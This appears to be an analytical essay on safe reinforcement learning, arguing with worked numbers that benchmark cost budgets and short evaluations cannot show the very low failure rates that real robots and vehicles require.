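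On the easiest Goal task, Tomilin and colleagues measured a cost per episode of 100.4 for PPO, 24.9 for PPO-Lag and 25.1 for an algorithm called FOCOPS. The two constrained policies finished almost exactly at the budget of 25, as CMDP theory predicts. Tomilin and colleagues call a policy safe if its average cost is below 25, so PPO-Lag counts as safe here and FOCOPS doesn't. PPO also counts as safe on two other tasks at the easiest level, where its cost stayed below 25 even though the algorithm ignores cost.

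The evaluation of each final policy ran for 128 episodes, which for the Goal task is about 17 minutes of simulated operation. If a policy incurred no cost in that time, the result would support, at 98% confidence, an upper bound of about 3% on the probability of failure per episode, or roughly 14 failures an hour.

Even with no failures, Belzner and Wirsing's longest checks, at 1,000 episodes each, would support only an upper bound of about 0.004 on the failure probability. That bound is about 7 million times the converted budget.

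### Why a smaller budget does not train a safer policy

Benchmark software accepts any budget, so a researcher could replace 25 with 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. Tomilin and colleagues tested PPO-Lag with budgets of 15, 25 and 35. The policies adapted to each budget, but lowering it from 25 to 15 reduced reward much more than raising it to 35 increased it. They suggest that an adjustable bound could also be useful in fields such as nuclear reactor control, which they say tolerate no margin for error, but the algorithms would have nothing to learn from at a budget as low as 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁰.

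A policy that exactly meets a budget of 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ failures per episode has an expected 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ failures in 10,000 episodes, so its measured cost will almost certainly be zero. Longer training hardly changes this. Tomilin and colleagues trained each policy for 500 million steps, which is about 1,100 hours of operation for the point robot. Even a policy that failed 1,000 times as often as a target of 10⁻⁷ per hour would have a 90% chance of no failures in that time.

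P3O and CRPO have the same problem as the Lagrangian methods, whose multipliers start at zero in CRAX. P3O multiplies the cost by a penalty coefficient that rises by 10% when the policy is over budget and falls by 10% when it is within budget. Starting from CRAX's setting of 0.01, the coefficient would shrink to about 3 × 10⁻⁷ after 100 updates without a cost. CRPO improves reward whenever the estimated cost is within budget, so it would never take a step to reduce cost. Until a failure happens, all three train much like an algorithm with no constraint.

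Strict budgets cause a different problem when costs are common enough to measure. Ma, Ji and Gao (2024), in *Adversarial Constrained Policy Optimization*, point out that training under a fixed budget can get stuck on a policy that is safe but earns little reward. Their algorithm starts with a generous budget and alternates between maximising reward within the current budget and minimising cost without losing the reward already gained. If it settles on a policy whose cost is still too high, it tightens the budget by a fraction of the remaining gap and repeats. On Safety-Gymnasium and walking-robot tasks, they report higher rewards than other algorithms achieved under the same final budget.

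Gradual tightening can't reach a converted failure-rate target, though it seems a sensible way to get from 25 to 15. If each adjustment halved the budget, 35 adjustments would bring it from 25 nearly to 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. But after only 20, the budget would be 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, and a policy exactly on budget would incur an expected 0.24 units of cost over 10,000 episodes. From then on, the algorithm usually couldn't determine whether the policy was within budget.

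### How much data a limit on probability needs

Some researchers limit the probability that an episode exceeds its cost budget, instead of limiting expected cost. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, require an episode's total discounted cost to stay within a budget with probability at least 1 − δ, and study how much data an algorithm needs to find a good policy that meets this requirement.

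The method estimates how the environment behaves instead of testing one policy after another. For every state-action pair, it samples the next state many times and works out which transition probabilities are compatible with the samples. It then tabulates the probability of going over budget from each state, for each amount of budget left and each time step. It works backwards from the last step and always uses the most dangerous compatible probabilities. If the true transition probabilities are among the compatible ones, the calculated risk can't be lower than the true risk.

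A team can use the same samples to certify any policy the method covers, including one chosen after seeing the data. If it retrained its robot every month, it would not need new evidence for each version, as long as the environment stayed the same. But the guarantee applies only to problems with a finite list of states and actions, and a robot with a camera has far too many states to list.

Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of samples needed is proportional to

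(states × actions) × [ 1 / ((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1 / ((1 − γ)ρ²) ]

where ε is the permitted loss of reward and ρ is a safety margin. Lu and Yi compare the learned policy with the best one whose violation probability is at most δ − ρ, so ρ can't be larger than δ. They also prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm can do much better.

With δ = 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ and γ = 0.99, the second term is at least 3 × 10²⁰ for each state-action pair. At a million samples per second, a simulator would need about 10 million years for a single pair, ignoring constant factors.

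That figure is probably much too pessimistic for rare failures. The lower bound is for the hardest problems of this type, and Lu and Yi do not state it specifically for a tiny δ. Rare yes-or-no events usually take less data to bound, and Lu and Yi's own rule for compatible probabilities suggests the same. If a state and action have two possible outcomes and n samples never produce the dangerous one, the rule allows that outcome a probability of at most about

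[ ln(n + 1) + ln(states × actions / ζ) ] / n

where ζ is the permitted chance that the guarantee is wrong. To keep the probability below 5.6 × 10⁻¹³ per step, with 10,000 combinations and ζ = 0.02, n has to be about 8 × 10¹³. A million samples a second would then take about 26,000 years for all the combinations. This is a huge improvement on the general formula, but still hopeless unless engineers can rule out failure in most states by other means.

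### Making failures common in simulation

A team can make a simulator produce failures more often, then correct the estimate for the change, as de Gelder and colleagues did for driving scenarios. They estimated the probability of injury when approaching a slower vehicle at about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is in the range that failure-rate targets require. This is the best evidence here that simulation can estimate such small probabilities. However, the controller was an adaptive cruise control that stayed the same throughout, and the estimate was for a known kind of scenario.

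Another technique, called splitting, divides the path to a failure into stages. Suppose a robot has to pass nine thresholds before it hits someone, for example by getting closer without slowing down, and it passes each with probability 0.1. The probability of a collision is then 10⁻⁹. If the simulator saves the runs that pass each threshold and starts the next 1,000 runs from there, it needs 9,000 short runs to estimate that probability with a standard error of about 30%. Ordinary simulation would need about 12 billion episodes for the same precision.

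Either technique could also provide a nonzero cost for updating a Lagrange multiplier. If the modified simulator produced a failure in 1 episode out of 100 for a policy exactly on budget, each failure would have an average weight of 5.6 × 10⁻⁸. The weighted cost would then be close to the budget instead of zero. But training changes the situations in which the policy fails, so the team would have to keep searching for new dangerous ones. Otherwise, the policy could learn to fail in situations the simulator rarely generates.

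Unknown flaws are a problem even if the policy never changes. The warehouse robot that fails to stop for someone crouching behind a pallet meets that situation at one crossing in 600 million. A set of 10,000 ordinary crossings will almost certainly include no such case, and nothing in it would suggest that pallet height matters. A search that starts from those crossings could therefore produce a precise estimate of the failure rate that is far too low.

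### Costs on precursors of harm

Placing the cost on something that comes before harm, such as passing too close to a person, gives training more events to learn from, as in the false-braking example. If 1 close pass in 10,000 injures someone, the budget can be 10,000 times larger, or 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ close passes per 20-second episode. That is still only 0.056 close passes in 10,000 episodes, so a training run of that length would usually include none.

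To get about 10 precursors in 10,000 episodes, the budget has to be 10⁻³ per episode. That budget is acceptable only if no more than 1 precursor in 1.8 million leads to harm. Showing this with 98% confidence takes about 7 million harmless precursors. Collecting them in ordinary episodes takes about 7 billion episodes, as many as testing the original target. The team saves time only if it starts simulations from precursor states, and then the result depends on whether those states resemble the ones the policy reaches on its own.

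Precursors are therefore good for training a policy, but they don't remove the need for evidence about when a precursor leads to harm. That evidence is easiest to get when it can be calculated from physics. For example, a robot's stopping distance at a given speed determines which close passes can end in a collision.

### Forbidding violations altogether

Ganai and colleagues call a cost budget "insufficient" for hard constraints such as collision avoidance, because it usually permits some violations. In *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026) object that expected cost spreads the danger of one moment over the whole episode. A car has to keep a safe distance at all times because a collision can happen in a single step.

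Ganai and colleagues instead build on reachability analysis, which identifies the states from which a controller can still avoid every unsafe state. For a car approaching a wall, these are the states with enough room to brake. At 60 km/h and a deceleration of 6 m/s², the car needs about 23 metres to stop. A controller that never lets the distance fall below the braking distance will not hit the wall, and showing this does not require running billions of episodes.

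The guarantee depends on the assumptions behind it. If a slippery road limits braking to 3 m/s², the car needs 46 metres to stop, and a controller that assumes stronger braking may crash. The failure rate then depends on how often the road is more slippery than engineers assumed. Exact calculations also become impractical as the number of variables grows, so Ganai and colleagues train a neural network to estimate reachability instead.

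Ganai and colleagues' network estimates the probability that the policy will reach an unsafe state, which equals the expected cost when a failure costs 1 and ends the episode. From states where zero violations are possible, the method maximises reward while keeping the expected cost at zero. From other states, it tries to keep the total cost low and return to safety. They acknowledge that in a random environment even the best policy may have some chance of a violation from many states. An engineer would still have to find out whether that chance was 10⁻³ or 10⁻¹⁰, and the network would learn it from the same kind of limited data.

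Lin and colleagues split the policy into a regular controller, meant to do the task well, and an emergency controller, meant to keep the system in its safe states. They train the emergency controller against the worst action the regular one could take, so its training doesn't assume that the regular controller acts safely. Safety engineers treat a separate protection function in a similar way, except that here the two controls act together.

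The emergency controller maximises

λ = the limit, as n grows, of (1/n) × ln P(no unsafe state in the first n steps)

If the probability of failure per step is small and steady, λ is almost exactly minus that probability. At 50 steps a second, a target of 10⁻⁷ failures per hour corresponds to λ = −5.6 × 10⁻¹³. So this approach, which rejects cost budgets, uses a measure very close to PFH. It also minimizes the failure rate instead of permitting failures up to a budget, which is closer to what an engineer wants from a protection function. But Lin and colleagues tested it on a small grid world and a driving task with a fixed layout, and the same shortage of failures would make it hard to learn λ to 13 decimal places.

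### Misleading scores or useful comparisons

The word "safe" in these benchmarks could easily mislead someone choosing an algorithm for a real robot. CRAX's summary table lists PPO-Lag as safe in 96% of cases, but this only means that its average cost was below 25 in that share of the task and difficulty combinations. A policy can be counted as safe while spending 90 seconds of every hour in forbidden zones. The average also doesn't show how the cost arises, as Eckel and colleagues complain.

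The benchmarks' designers mostly make limited claims about real-world use. Ray and colleagues say that Safety Gym's tasks are inspired by practical problems in robotics but are "not exact simulations" of them. Ji and colleagues warn that their results may not transfer well to complex, safety-critical applications. On this reading, a budget of 25 gives every algorithm the same task and should not be treated as a safety requirement.

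The second reading seems fairer to the researchers, but it doesn't help a safety engineer much, because a ranking at a budget of 25 may not hold at a far stricter one. Even at 25, the rankings vary with the task and the training settings. FOCOPS did well on CRAX's navigation tasks but barely learned several of the walking ones. On a box-pushing task, changing one setting that limits how much PPO-based algorithms can change the policy in each update raised PPO-Lag's reward from about 25 to 81, enough to overtake FOCOPS. These results don't show which algorithm would perform best if failures almost never appeared in training.

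Faster simulators could make benchmarks more informative. CRAX runs the Goal task at around a million steps a second on one graphics processor, so a million episodes of a finished policy would take roughly 17 minutes. If entering a zone counted as a failure and the policy never entered one in those episodes, the result would support a failure probability below about 4 × 10⁻⁶ per episode, compared with 3% for 128 episodes. Supporting a rate of 10⁻⁷ failures per hour would take about 200 days at the same speed. With Safety-Gymnasium, which peaked at 20,000 steps a second or less in Tomilin and colleagues' tests, it would take at least 28 years.
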